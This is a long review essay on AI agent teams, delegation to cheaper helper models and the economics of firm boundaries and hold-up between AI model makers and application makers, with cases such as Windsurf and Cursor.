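Teams do better when a task involves more material than one agent can handle well. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a system whose orchestrator creates helpers as needed and chooses a model for each from a pool of six. They compared a team led by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, with Haiku working alone on the same budget. On the task of writing a long survey of several research papers, Haiku alone scored 26.2, or 31.3 when given the team's budget, and the team scored 40.5.

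The team also outperformed the single agent at answering questions about document collections averaging over 200,000 tokens, and at gathering facts from the web into a table. It did not outperform the single agent at finding the causes of software failures, where the team scored only 2 out of 100. The single agent spent its extra money repeatedly revising its own work, which may not be the best use of it. The helpers were different models, so this is closer to a test of specialisation than the experiments with copies. But all six were general-purpose models, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing between them from the benefit of giving each helper less to read.

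Larger teams eventually become wasteful even on suitable work. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total use kept rising as teams grew. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic report that agents use 15 times the usual number of tokens, and Tran and Kiela cite Anthropic's view that much of the advantage of teams comes from this extra computation. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that work with data, adding an orchestrator multiplied the cost of a task by 1.7 to 4.0, depending on the group of models.

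### Cheap helpers for an expensive model

A team of agents can finish a long task while reading less text than one agent working alone. A lone agent rereads its whole history at every step, and that history keeps growing. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, an agent that takes 100 steps reads about 5 million tokens. Ten helpers that take ten steps each read 550,000 tokens in total, and the agent in charge reads only their reports. AI companies heavily discount text that a model has recently read, but they still charge for it.

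*Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) uses this to cut the cost of using a frontier model, one of the most capable available. The system is built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol takes charge of the task, decides what to delegate and writes the final code. A much smaller model searches through files, runs tests and reports back.

On 50 long programming tasks, GPT-6.1-Sol alone solved 29 at an average cost of $2.11. With help from Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, it also solved 29, and the average total cost fell to $0.81. On shorter tasks, the total cost fell to between 43% and 57% of the original. Qwen3.8-27B alone solved only 5 of 30 long tasks. MiniCPM5-2B, an even smaller model, solved none alone but was nearly as useful a helper as Qwen3.8-27B.

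Much of the saving came from better organisation. The "single" system was already a team, because GPT-6.1-Sol had started copies of itself as helpers on 98% of the long tasks even without the small model. When Gu and Lin told it to delegate investigation and testing, keep the main coding for itself and ask for short reports, its cost fell to 60% of what it had been, still using copies of itself. Replacing the copies with a small model brought the cost of GPT-6.1-Sol down to about a third. Without those instructions, the team with MiniCPM5-2B solved only 22 tasks.

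This is good evidence that a mixed team can cost less than a uniform one. It is weaker evidence for specialists, because Qwen3.8-27B is a general model doing a narrow job. The mixed team was also slower, taking 38 minutes instead of 25 on a typical long task. The saving depended on how the leading model worked. Claude Opus 5.5, which plans more before it acts and takes far fewer steps, still cost 69% as much with helpers as without them.

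The division of labour also matters. Gu and Lin mention another 2026 study of coding teams, by Keenan Samway and colleagues, in which cheap models were worth using to plan but not to carry out the plan. In Delegent, the cheap model does the legwork rather than either of those jobs, and the frontier model checks its results. This fits fairly well with Drexler's later expectation that versatile models would coordinate the rest, except that the versatile model also does the hardest part of the job.

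### One product, several models

AI companies' products show a similar mixture. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced a confusing list of models in ChatGPT, including separate ones for quick answers and for longer reasoning, with GPT-5. Customers now saw one system, but it still contained a fast model and a slower reasoning model, with a router that chose between them for each request.

Product lines have not shrunk to one model since then. In late 2026, researchers were using both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1-Sol from OpenAI, and Claude Code by default sends some minor calls to Haiku. These are all general models, and a company that offers several of them can charge less for easy work. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, a basic run cost $8.46 per task with GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with GLM, a Chinese open model. A router that recognised some of the tasks GLM could handle would quickly save more than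 it cost.

Price is thus the best-supported reason to keep more than one model. Speed can be another. A phone's autocorrect, for example, has to work between keystrokes and can't wait for a large model in a distant data centre. A specialist may also be more accurate if it learns from records that the makers of general models don't have, such as a factory's history of machine faults, but a general model with access to the same records might do just as well.

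Mixing different models doesn't guarantee better answers. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama with a model from the Qwen family, the models' mistakes became less similar, but voting accuracy rose by only 0.3 percentage points. To gain more, a system would need specialists with more knowledge of their own subjects and a way to identify which one to rely on.

### A fair test

To settle the dispute over technical integration, researchers would need to vary specialisation, division of labour and joint training separately. They could start with one foundation model and build four systems from it:

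- a single agent, fine-tuned on examples of every part of the job
- a team of identical copies of that agent
- a team of specialists, each fine-tuned on one part of the job and connected through fixed interfaces
- the same specialists after further training together on the final result

The single agent must get all the training data that the specialists get between them, or the specialists could win just by having seen more examples. All four systems need the same tools and the same total budget, which should include training, spread over the expected number of uses. If the budgets can't match exactly, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule for comparing systems is useful. Under this rule, a study can credit a team with an advantage only if its rival had at least as many resources, and can rule out an advantage only if the rival had no more.

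If the specialists beat the copies, specialisation helps. If the jointly trained system beats the separate specialists, that would support Shah's claim about end-to-end training. If the single agent beats the copies, that would show that dividing the job does more harm than good. Researchers should repeat the test on jobs that divide easily and on jobs whose steps must be done in order. They should also vary the number of uses, because a specialist that is the worse choice for a thousand invoices may be the better choice for a billion.

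They should also include requests unlike anything in the training data, to check Shah's expectation that modular services would cope better with these.

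## Do AI agents make it cheaper to trade or to merge?

Dai expected cheap coordination to produce one enormous organisation, and Millidge expected trade to become so easy that separate firms would act like one. Other researchers expect AI agents to break firms up. All of them assume that costs will fall, but Coase's boundary between firm and market moves only if the cost of using the market and the cost of organising work inside the firm fall at different rates.

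Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, show this with a simple model of a company's legal work. Suppose a company needs *q* contract reviews a year. A law firm charges *p* for each one. Doing them in-house costs *c* each, plus a fixed amount *F* every year to keep the necessary people and knowledge. If *p* is greater than *c*, the break-even point has the same form as it did for a specialist model, and the company should do its own reviews when

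*q* > *F*/(*p* − *c*)

If the law firm charges $500 per review and an in-house review costs $300 plus a fixed $100,000 a year, working in-house is cheaper above a threshold of 500 reviews a year. If AI halves all three costs, the threshold is still 500. If AI only cuts the cost of an in-house review, to $100, the threshold falls to 250 and more companies will stop hiring law firms. But if law firms use AI and competition lowers their price to $350 while an in-house review still costs $300, the threshold rises to 2,000. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* notes that Williamson likewise included a transaction's frequency among the attributes that determine where it belongs.

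### Agents that bargain

*The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues on AI agents in digital markets, makes the most direct case for more trade. Learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and monitoring compliance make up much of the cost of using a market, and agents could do all of these very cheaply. An agent can request dozens of quotes at once. Its time costs only computation, so it could start negotiating for a holiday rental more than a year ahead. The chapter predicts significant shifts in what firms make and what they buy, but it doesn't give the direction of those shifts because it doesn't model the cost of doing the work inside a firm.

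Cheap trading also creates new costs. If agents make applying for a job nearly effortless, employers will receive a flood of applications and find it harder to choose. Sellers may respond to better shoppers by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but they largely persisted. Platforms may also push customers towards agents that the platform supplies, which Shahidi and colleagues call "bowling-shoe" agents. Such an agent has good information about the platform's products but may favour the ones the platform wants to sell.

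The economist Kevin Bryan (2025) doubts that better search and negotiation will soon lead companies to buy much more from outsiders. In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, he gives the example of a car manufacturer whose agent is buying a component that may need changes later. The agent has to learn what the rest of the company is trying to do, partly from people whose careers depend on its choice. A worker might hide how much time the new component would save. The agent could perhaps write a 20,000-page contract that covers more contingencies than anyone could understand. But if a person has to sign it, it is unclear whether they should be liable for terms they can't read.

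Bryan compares AI agents to the petrol engine, which changed farming mainly through the tractor, and only after farms, suppliers and mechanics had adapted. He expects a similar delay for agents, though he bases this on history rather than measurement. Part of his argument applies to both sides of Coase's comparison, because some workers inside the car company will also hide things from an agent that supervises them.

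### One connection instead of 190

*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) makes a more specific prediction of smaller firms. It starts from a problem that software engineers met when they split large programs into separate services. If every service has to connect directly to every other, the number of connections grows as fast as the number of pairs of workers did in the model of Dai's growing company. Twenty services need 190 connections, and somebody has to maintain each one as the services change. With a shared protocol, a standard way for programs to communicate, each service connects once to the standard. Twenty services then need only 20 connections, and adding another service takes one more instead of 20.

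Companies tried something like this before with the "enterprise service bus", a central system that passed messages between programs. It required rigid data formats, so it tended to break when a program changed. Klein and Wieczorek think language models can avoid this by translating between formats and repairing connections themselves. They expect many small specialist agents to compete for work, with a thin layer of shared protocols between them and the customer's interface. They call this design "headless" because the interface is separate from the agents that do the work.

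The protocol reduces the cost of connecting services, but someone still has to check their output, and that cost grows with the number of tasks. Suppose each connection costs $500 a year to maintain, and the company checks 100,000 tasks a year at $2 each. Moving from 190 connections to 20 cuts maintenance from $95,000 to $10,000. Checking still costs $200,000, so the total falls by only 29%.

The cost of checking a task also depends on how many providers worked on it. Klein and Wieczorek write the cost for a task with *k* providers as

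*bk*<sup>γ</sup> + *dqk*<sup>2</sup>

The first part is the cost of checking each provider's work separately. If the company can reuse the same tests for different providers, γ is less than 1 and this cost grows more slowly than the number of providers. The second part is the cost of checking that the providers' work fits together, where *q* is the share of providers whose results must agree. Suppose *b* and *d* are both $1 and γ is ½. Checking the work of 16 independent providers then costs $4. If a quarter of them must agree with each other, the second part adds $64.

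Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect their arrangement to work for research, drafting and analysis, where people can easily review the results and switch suppliers, but not for a bank's core ledger, where every entry must be consistent with the others.

The fall from 190 to 20 follows from arithmetic, but it exaggerates the benefit for any system in which most services never needed to communicate with each other. Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge that they assume γ is below 1, and they have not tested their forecast against data on firm sizes. They also founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business. Others could test their model's predictions that, as the number of providers grows, the engineering work needed to add another and the coordination cost per task should both stay roughly constant.

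Cheaper connections would help a large company's departments as much as separate firms, so Klein and Wieczorek's case for smaller firms also depends on how quickly knowledge goes out of date. If keeping up with changes in tax law costs $1 million a year, a specialist with 200 clients can recover the money by charging each of them $5,000, while a company that wants its own system has to pay the full amount. They think this advantage will outweigh cheaper supervision in fast-changing fields such as medicine, law and software. They expect AI to make firms larger in logistics and manufacturing, where they regard knowledge as more stable.

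Even in the fast-changing fields, they predict a few enormous orchestrators alongside the many specialists, with medium-sized firms squeezed between them.

### Open standards and the firms that control them

Companies already have a shared standard of this kind, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to give AI systems a common way to connect to outside tools and data. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found 8,401 valid projects across six marketplaces, but classed more than half of them as abandoned or of low value. Many programs still sent messages using a method that the standard had officially dropped, and adoption of its replacement was 27.9%. One connection per service is enough only if that connection keeps working when the standard changes.

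These figures measure the use of a protocol, which is poor evidence about the size of firms. A company can use MCP to buy from outsiders or to connect its own databases and programs, so wide adoption would be compatible with either more trade or larger firms.

An open standard also doesn't settle who controls the customer. *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) considers companies that sell specialised AI products for fields such as accounting and law. Customers used to buy a complete product because assembling the pieces themselves cost more than the seller's markup. A general-purpose agent can now do much of the assembly, so some founders and investors advise specialist companies to give up their own interface and let other companies' agents call on their expertise.

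Hydari and Muzaffar think this is good advice for some companies and ruinous for others. The company that runs the orchestrator can copy a specialist's product or send its customers to a rival. It can also see which tools people use, where those tools fail and which answers people correct. Business contracts often forbid it to train models on customers' data, but it can still learn much about what to build next. It can do all this without breaking the open protocol. In 2023 OpenAI featured the software company Wolfram in its plugin programme for ChatGPT, and later ended the programme unilaterally.

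When a service is cheap to assemble from specialists' services, the specialists can therefore remain separate firms while one orchestrator controls the sale and may decide which of them gets work.

### Learning that spreads within a firm

The case for larger firms also rests on things AI systems can do that people can't. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh describe a feedback loop like the one in Drexler's fleet of self-driving cars, in which agents produce data as they work and the firm copies each improvement to all of them. They expect agents to keep improving with more data than any person could absorb. If each additional unit of output then becomes cheaper to produce, the largest firm's advantage grows as it sells more.

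Hadfield and Koh also think AI could help firms enter new industries, because skills learned in one may transfer to another and because AI makes it cheaper to manage very different activities together. In a model that Koh developed with two other economists, firms can merge to combine their capabilities or split to divide them. As the cost of holding many capabilities falls and different markets come to value similar ones, the modeled economy switches suddenly from many specialists to a few large firms that operate across many industries. Applying this result to AI means assuming that AI will lower these costs far enough, and Hadfield and Koh present much of their argument as questions for economists.

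The feedback loop is a better argument for large firms than for broad ones. A bookkeeping company that serves 1,000 restaurants will process far more invoices than any restaurant's own accounts department, so it should have the better bookkeeping agent, which gives the restaurants more reason to buy from it. This is close to Klein and Wieczorek's argument for specialists. Learning that transfers between industries is a better reason for one firm to do several kinds of work, unless firms can get the same benefit by renting a general model.

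### Hayek's local knowledge

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of people on the spot. A shopkeeper knows which customers will buy peppermint ice cream, but would struggle to tell a planner all such details in time for them to be useful. Hayek concluded that the people with this knowledge should make the decisions themselves.

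Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens to this argument if AI can record local knowledge and send it to headquarters. They adapt Grossman and Hart's theory of ownership to a chain of cafés. A manager who owns the café has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because they can still profit from that knowledge if they fall out with the chain. In the model, it is better for managers to own the cafés as long as their knowledge cannot be transferred to anyone else.

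Once the knowledge can travel, the answer depends on how much the cafés gain from central coordination. Suppose there are *N* cafés and headquarters can process information about *K* of them. Let λ be the number of times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs the cafés together. Let α be the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could achieve without headquarters. Central ownership is then certain to be better if

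λ > (*N*/*K*)(1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 20 cafés and an α of 0.2, a headquarters that can keep track of only ten needs a λ above 2.44, which means coordination has to add more than 144% to the value of a manager's effort. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 20, λ only has to be above 1.22, so coordination has to add more than 22%.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig derive this result properly, but they assume that managers cannot cooperate with each other unless headquarters takes part. This rules out the main alternative, in which specialists cooperate without a headquarters through a shared protocol, as Klein and Wieczorek's do.

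The two works use the same arithmetic to reach opposite conclusions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that a headquarters replaces *n*(*n* − 1) links between managers, counting each direction separately, with *n* links to the centre. For 20 managers, that means 20 links instead of 380. This is a good argument for having a hub, but it gives no reason for one company to own everything connected to it, since a hub can be a published standard as well as a head office.

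Better recording can also let AI share headquarters' knowledge with every café, so local managers may be able to make decisions that once needed the head office. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this, but expect decisions to be centralised where one café's choices strongly affect the others. They also allow for local decisions where a central one would come too late, as with a rover on Mars.

Their evidence comes mostly from before generative AI. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a program at headquarters to tell its stores when to mix dough, what to bake and when to give away samples. Across American retail, the four-firm concentration ratio (the market share of the four largest companies) rose from below 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Companies that invested heavily in information technology also tended to grow, mainly in sales rather than number of employees. Cheap shipping,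 franchising and takeovers could explain some of the same trends, so these figures are only suggestive about AI.

Tests of these theories could give different results depending on whether they measure a company's size by sales or by employees. A company could use AI to double its sales with half its staff, and would then look larger by sales but smaller by employees.

### Checking the work and answering for it

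Both sides expect AI to make work much cheaper to produce, but Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the work will not become equally cheap to check. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of checking the result can fall. Agents will therefore be able to do more and more work that nobody can afford to check. Having other AI systems check the work may not help enough, because they may share the agents' blind spots.

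That human limit is an assumption of the model. The assumption is reasonable for judging whether a hospital's design suits its patients, but much less so for software that has to pass a fixed set of automatic tests.

Cheaper computation does little to reduce the cost of using an agent when its mistakes are expensive. Suppose an agent uses 10 cents' worth of computation for a task and has one chance in a thousand of making a $5,000 mistake. The expected cost of the mistake is $5, so the task costs $5.10 on average. If computation becomes ten times cheaper, the average cost falls only to $5.01.

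None of this automatically favours doing work in-house. If checking a contract takes an hour whether it was written inside or outside the firm, checking gives the firm no reason to change which work it does itself. Doing work in-house becomes more attractive if outsiders' work is harder to check, or if an outsider can't take responsibility for it.

In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar argue that a company can easily buy a service from outside when the result is cheap to check and the supplier can take responsibility for it, as is often the case with extracting data from documents. When either condition fails, the organisation that has to defend the result should keep control of the evidence, the review and the final approval, even if connecting the software to an outside agent is technically easy. For example, an agent may draft part of an audit, but the auditor who signs the conclusion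 needs to know what evidence supports it and who reviewed it.

Many jobs contain work of both kinds. A law firm could buy citation checks from a specialist and still take responsibility for the brief it files in court. The theory therefore implies a limit on how finely companies can divide a job, but it doesn't imply that customers should do the whole job themselves instead of, for example, hiring an auditor.

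Splitting up the work also creates what Hydari and Muzaffar call "rule debt". An insurer might use a prompt to tell an agent which claims to send to a manager, and that prompt is then part of the company's policy. If the policy changes, somebody has to find, rewrite and test every prompt that contains the old rule. This is easy with a few agents, but a company that uses hundreds from different suppliers may lose track of its own rules.

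Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate their theory with cases but do not test it statistically. They expect the boundary to move over time. Software already does some work that once seemed to be a matter of professional judgement. It does much of the searching in large legal document reviews, and automated advisers manage investments under the same legal duties as human advisers.

Liability for agents' mistakes could favour either large or small firms. Catalini and colleagues expect software companies to sell insured results instead of tools. A company that promises to pay for its agents' mistakes needs plenty of capital, and good data to keep the mistakes rare, which seems to favour large firms. Yet Catalini and colleagues also suggest that a firm might shrink to one person directing many agents. The two predictions are compatible if small firms can buy insurance from large ones. Much also depends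 on the law, because in the model a firm that does not have to pay for failures spends as little on checking as it can, and largely escapes one of the main costs of using outside agents.

### What companies have done so far

Legal services in the United States offer some of the best evidence on whether AI has moved the boundary of the firm. Zhang and colleagues used census data to measure the share of lawyers employed by private companies who worked outside the legal-services industry, mostly in-house for other businesses. That share rose substantially during the 2010s, before generative AI, but only from 28.7% to 29.0% between 2019 and 2024. Industries that adopted more AI did not hire noticeably more lawyers.

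Businesses seem to have moved work from some outside suppliers to others. In 2025, revenue at the largest American law firms grew by 13% while their billable hours barely changed, and demand grew faster at cheaper firms. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clients may be taking their most price-sensitive work elsewhere, which lets the expensive firms charge more for the work that remains. However, much of the shift began before generative AI, and higher average fees could simply reflect a different mix of work.

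More individuals are doing their own legal work. From 2005 to 2022, between 9.5% and 12.1% of federal civil cases not brought by prisoners involved someone without a lawyer. By fiscal year 2025, 16.8% did. The share rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' cases in the same districts, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier trend. The increase was concentrated in cases where people have to write their own complaint, which is where AI should help most. The timing fits the spread of ChatGPT, though other gradual changes could have contributed.

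Zhang and colleagues work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI, but these court and employment figures come from public records. A more important weakness is that the employment data end in 2024 and count lawyers rather than the work they do. An in-house department with good AI tools could take over work from law firms without hiring anyone. The technology may also have been too unreliable to shift much work between law firms and in-house departments. In an October 2026 test of complex legal tasks, the best model fully completed only about a quarter of them.

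In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) found a clearer change in spending. Firms that replaced outsourced tasks with AI services cut the cost by roughly a factor of ten, although the effects appeared gradually and varied between firms. This change is hard to classify as making or buying. A company that replaces a freelance illustrator with an AI service still pays an outside supplier, but one of its employees now directs the work and checks the result.

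Large firms have so far adopted AI more than small ones. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%. Adoption reached 50–60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. AI may help those firms grow, but the survey can't show that it has. Large firms could also adopt AI sooner because they have more money and technical staff.

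*Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* (Babina, 2026) warns that some datasets on AI measure what firms build internally while others measure what they outsource. Researchers who treat both as "AI adoption" could reach opposite conclusions about the boundary of the firm.

### When firms should shrink or grow

Together, the models predict smaller firms for work that divides into separate pieces, where customers can check each piece cheaply and the supplier can take responsibility for it. Fast-changing knowledge also favors smaller firms, because specialists can spread the cost of keeping up across many customers. Customers must also be able to switch between orchestrators, or the specialists may survive only until an orchestrator builds its own version of their service. Extracting figures from invoices meets most of these conditions today.

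They predict larger firms where decisions strongly affect each other, the centre can get and use the information it needs, and a contract or shared standard can't coordinate those decisions as well. A retail chain that constantly moves stock between its shops is a plausible example. They also predict that firms will expand into new industries if what their agents learn in one industry is valuable in another and the firms would lose by licensing it to others.

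Both predictions could come true within one industry. A few orchestrators might control the interface customers use while thousands of specialists compete to do the work, and firms in between might mainly sell their willingness to take responsibility. Researchers could detect this better by tracking firms' relationships with suppliers than by counting employees. They could measure how much of each firm's spending goes to outside suppliers, how many suppliers share it, and whether those suppliers can reach customers without going through an orchestrator.

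## Does the risk of hold-up push model makers and application makers together?

An application maker builds a product on an AI model bought from a model maker. It may spend months fitting the product to that model, and the model maker can then raise the price or stop selling. Agents that bargain well do not obviously reduce this risk, since a better negotiator is better at noticing when the other side has no alternative. A serious enough risk gives the two companies a reason to merge even if neither would run the other's business especially well.

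### A press that is expensive to move

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, used a printing press to explain hold-up. The owner installs the press for a newspaper publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and paying for it costs another $4,000, so the owner breaks even. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day for the same service.

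Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and offer only $3,600. The owner accepts because he would do worse with the second publisher. The first publisher has then taken $1,900 a day that the owner was counting on to pay for the press. Without a second publisher, up to $3,000 a day would be at risk, because moving the press elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of only $1,000 a day.

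The owner can also hold up the publisher by inventing a breakdown or threatening to remove the press, because a newspaper loses a great deal if it misses a day. The threat may work even if it is illegal, because a court could take too long to help. Both sides will therefore spend money to protect themselves. The publisher might keep a spare press that it would not otherwise need, and the owner might choose a less specialised machine.

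Unlike ordinary monopoly power, this power can arise in a market with many sellers. Ten press owners might have competed for the publisher's business, but only one has a press in the building. Similarly, a start-up can choose among five AI models in January and have only one practical supplier by June.

Klein and colleagues, like Williamson, expected firms to merge more often as their investments become more specialised. They used this to explain why newspapers generally own their presses while book publishers generally do not. A book publisher can delay printing and use a printer in any part of the country. Magazines fall in between, and their publishers tend to sign long-term contracts with outside printers. Whether an application maker resembles a newspaper or a book publisher depends mostly on how long it takes to switch models.

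### Which investment ownership protects

In Grossman and Hart's theory of ownership, a merger moves the risk of hold-up as well as reducing it. Oliver Hart and John Moore extended the theory to groups of people and assets in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), treating ownership as the power to exclude others from an asset.

The effect on each side's reason to invest is easy to calculate if they bargain as equals. Suppose an investment adds *V* to what they earn together, and the investor would keep a share *s* of that if they broke up. In an equal bargain, the investor gets what they would have had anyway plus half of what both gain by staying together:

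*sV* + (*V* − *sV*)/2 = *V*(1 + *s*)/2

The investor pays the whole cost but keeps only part of the gain, so they invest if that part exceeds the cost. This matters even if the two sides never break up, because the possibility of a breakup is enough to determine how they divide the money.

A hypothetical application maker can spend 60 on fitting its product to a model, for a gain of 100. If the firms are separate, it would keep only 10% of that gain if the two sides stopped working together. If it owned the model too, it would keep 60%, because the rest depends on the model maker's staff. If the model maker owned everything, the application maker's staff would keep none of the gain if they left.

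The model maker can spend 45 on improvements that produce a gain of 80. Other customers can use these improvements, so 60% of the gain would survive a break-up if the model maker stayed separate or owned both firms, but none would survive if the application maker owned the model.

| Arrangement | Application maker keeps | Model maker keeps | Who invests | Joint gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
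| Separate firms | 55 | 64 | Model maker | 35 |
| Application maker owns both | 80 | 40 | Application maker | 40 |
| Model maker owns both | 50 | 64 | Model maker | 35 |

The best arrangement is for the application maker to buy the model maker. But this gains only 40 of a possible 75, because the model maker's people no longer have enough reason to make their own improvements.

A small change in the figures reverses the answer. Suppose the model maker's investment costs 55 and returns 100. Separate firms now gain 45 jointly, because the model maker keeps 80 and so invests. If the application maker owned both firms, the model maker's people would keep only 50 and would not invest, so the joint gain would still be 40. If the model maker owned both, the joint gain would also be 45, but the merger would add nothing to cover its own cost. Integration protects one investment but can weaken another,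 so the case for it depends on which investment matters more.

The example assumes that people make both investments and care about their own share. If AI systems did the improving and shared the owner's goals, as Dai supposed, the owner of a merged firm could have both investments and the full 75. This would make a merger more attractive than it is with human staff. Separate firms would gain much less from such systems, because each firm's systems would share only their own owner's goals and the owners would still bargain.

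Hart and Moore also concluded that assets should have one owner if they are useless apart, and separate owners if they are just as useful apart as together. The maker of a leading AI model has thousands of customers and would lose little if one left. Many applications can run on several models. By this reasoning, most model makers and application makers should stay separate, and only pairs that have adapted unusually closely to each other should merge.

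### What economists found when they checked

Kirk Monteverde and David Teece ran one of the first statistical tests in 1982. Across 133 car components used by General Motors (GM) and Ford, they found that the more engineering effort a component took to develop, the more likely the company was to make it itself. Monteverde and Teece reasoned that whoever develops a complicated part acquires know-how that other suppliers lack, so a car company that let a supplier do the work would find it hard to switch to another.

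This is useful evidence for AI because the investment is in knowledge rather than heavy machinery. An application maker can switch its software to another model with a few lines of code, but its knowledge of how one model behaves could still tie it to that model's supplier. However, the study measured engineering effort, not hold-up itself. Car companies might also make complicated parts in-house because engineers coordinate better within the same firm.

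Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade reviewed the wider evidence in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (2007). Across many industries, firms were more likely to integrate when their investments were specific to the relationship and when transactions were complex, much as transaction-cost theory predicts. Far fewer studies had tested the ownership model directly. A test would need to measure how much each side would gain from extra effort under owners it never had, and companies do not publish figures like the *s* in the example. Since modest changes in those figures can reverse the model's prediction, evidence that supports Williamson's theory does not necessarily support Grossman and Hart's.

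The most famous example of hold-up, between GM and Fisher Body, is also the most disputed. In 1919 GM bought 60% of Fisher, which made car bodies, and agreed to buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years at cost plus 17.6%. Demand for closed cars then grew much faster than expected. Klein and colleagues argued that Fisher exploited the contract by using too much labour and refusing to build plants near GM's, since higher costs meant higher profits. In their account, GM bought the rest of Fisher in 1926 to end this exploitation.

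Coase went back to the case in 2000 and concluded that the hold-up never happened. GM already owned most of the shares, and Fisher did build plants near GM's. That year, Robert Freeland argued that GM completed the purchase largely to keep the Fisher brothers working for it, and that the purchase made GM more vulnerable to them because it now depended on their skills.

Benjamin Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, had meanwhile defended the example, but argued that a rigid long-term contract can itself create hold-up if circumstances change enough, as the cost-plus price did in his account. He also argued that buying a company gives the buyer control of a working organisation, whose members would find it hard to leave all at once.

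Economists still disagree about why GM bought Fisher, even after decades of studying company records. Explanations of recent AI deals rest mostly on press statements and leaks, so they deserve less confidence.

### Cutting off a rival

Hold-up theory predicts that a supplier will ask a dependent customer for more money, not that it will refuse to sell, because the supplier earns nothing from a customer it turns away. A refusal is easier to understand if the customer is a rival or might copy the supplier's work, or if the supplier thinks selling would be dangerous.

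Suppose a model maker earns *m* for each user of another company's coding tool and *M* for each user of its own. If it cuts off the other tool, a share *d* of that tool's users moves to its own. The cut-off is profitable if

*dM* > *m*

If the model maker earns $10 a month from each of the other company's users and $40 from each of its own, it gains by refusing to sell to that company when more than a quarter of that company's users would switch to the model maker's product.

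In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of its direct supply of Claude models to the coding tool Windsurf, with less than a week's notice according to Windsurf's chief executive. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was going to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting customers.

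Rivalry with OpenAI best explains why Anthropic cut its direct supply of models to Windsurf, and the shortage of computing power is a plausible second reason. Nobody has reported that Anthropic offered to restore supply for a higher price. Before the news of its planned sale to OpenAI, Windsurf had competed with Anthropic's coding tool without losing its supply. After the OpenAI deal collapsed in July, another AI company, Cognition, bought Windsurf, and Anthropic soon resumed direct supply.

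Google had meanwhile hired Windsurf's chief executive and several of its researchers, and licensed its technology for about $2.4 billion. Klein and colleagues warned that owning the machines does not solve hold-up if the valuable knowledge is in an employee's head. Google seems to have wanted the people and the right to use the technology more than the company.

The motive for a cut-off matters little to an application maker that is deciding whether to invest. In the earlier example, suppose 30% of its gain of 100 would survive a break-up. It would keep 65 after bargaining, enough to justify spending 60. But if there is also a 20% chance that the supplier will refuse to deal at all, the expected amount falls to

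0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 30 = 58

and it won't invest. Rivalry can therefore discourage the same investments as hold-up, and give application makers the same reason to find a safer source of models.

### Cursor finds a model maker and loses one

Cursor, a coding tool that grew by selling access to other companies' models, began early to reduce its dependence on them. In October 2025 it introduced its own coding model, Composer. OpenAI and Anthropic were supplying Cursor while selling their own coding tools, so the risk of hold-up gave Cursor an obvious reason to build a model. It had other reasons too. An application maker that pays a model maker's markup and then adds its own has the same problem as Dai's toy company, which paid $6 for a $2 motor. Cursor also had valuable data, and had already described training its autocomplete feature on whether programmers accepted its suggestions.

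Training a leading model takes more computing power than most application makers can afford. In April 2026 Cursor announced a partnership to train models with SpaceX, which had taken over Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. According to AP's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026), SpaceX had the right to buy Cursor or pay $10 billion for their work together.

This arrangement resembles the option contracts that Georg Nöldeke and Klaus Schmidt analyzed in 1995. They showed that such a contract can remove the hold-up problem in theory, because it fixes the terms before either side invests and lets one of them decide whether the deal goes ahead. The contract works only if a court can tell whether the seller delivered. Joint model training is harder to verify than a delivery of car bodies, which may be why this option was for the whole company.

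SpaceX chose to buy Cursor, an AI coding startup. *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026), a June report from the Florida television station WPLG, describes the purchase as an attempt to gain an edge over Anthropic and OpenAI. When the sale closed in August, Cursor (2026) said its reasons were access to what it called the world's largest fleet of GPUs, the chips used for training AI, and the ability to build models that were stronger and cheaper to run.

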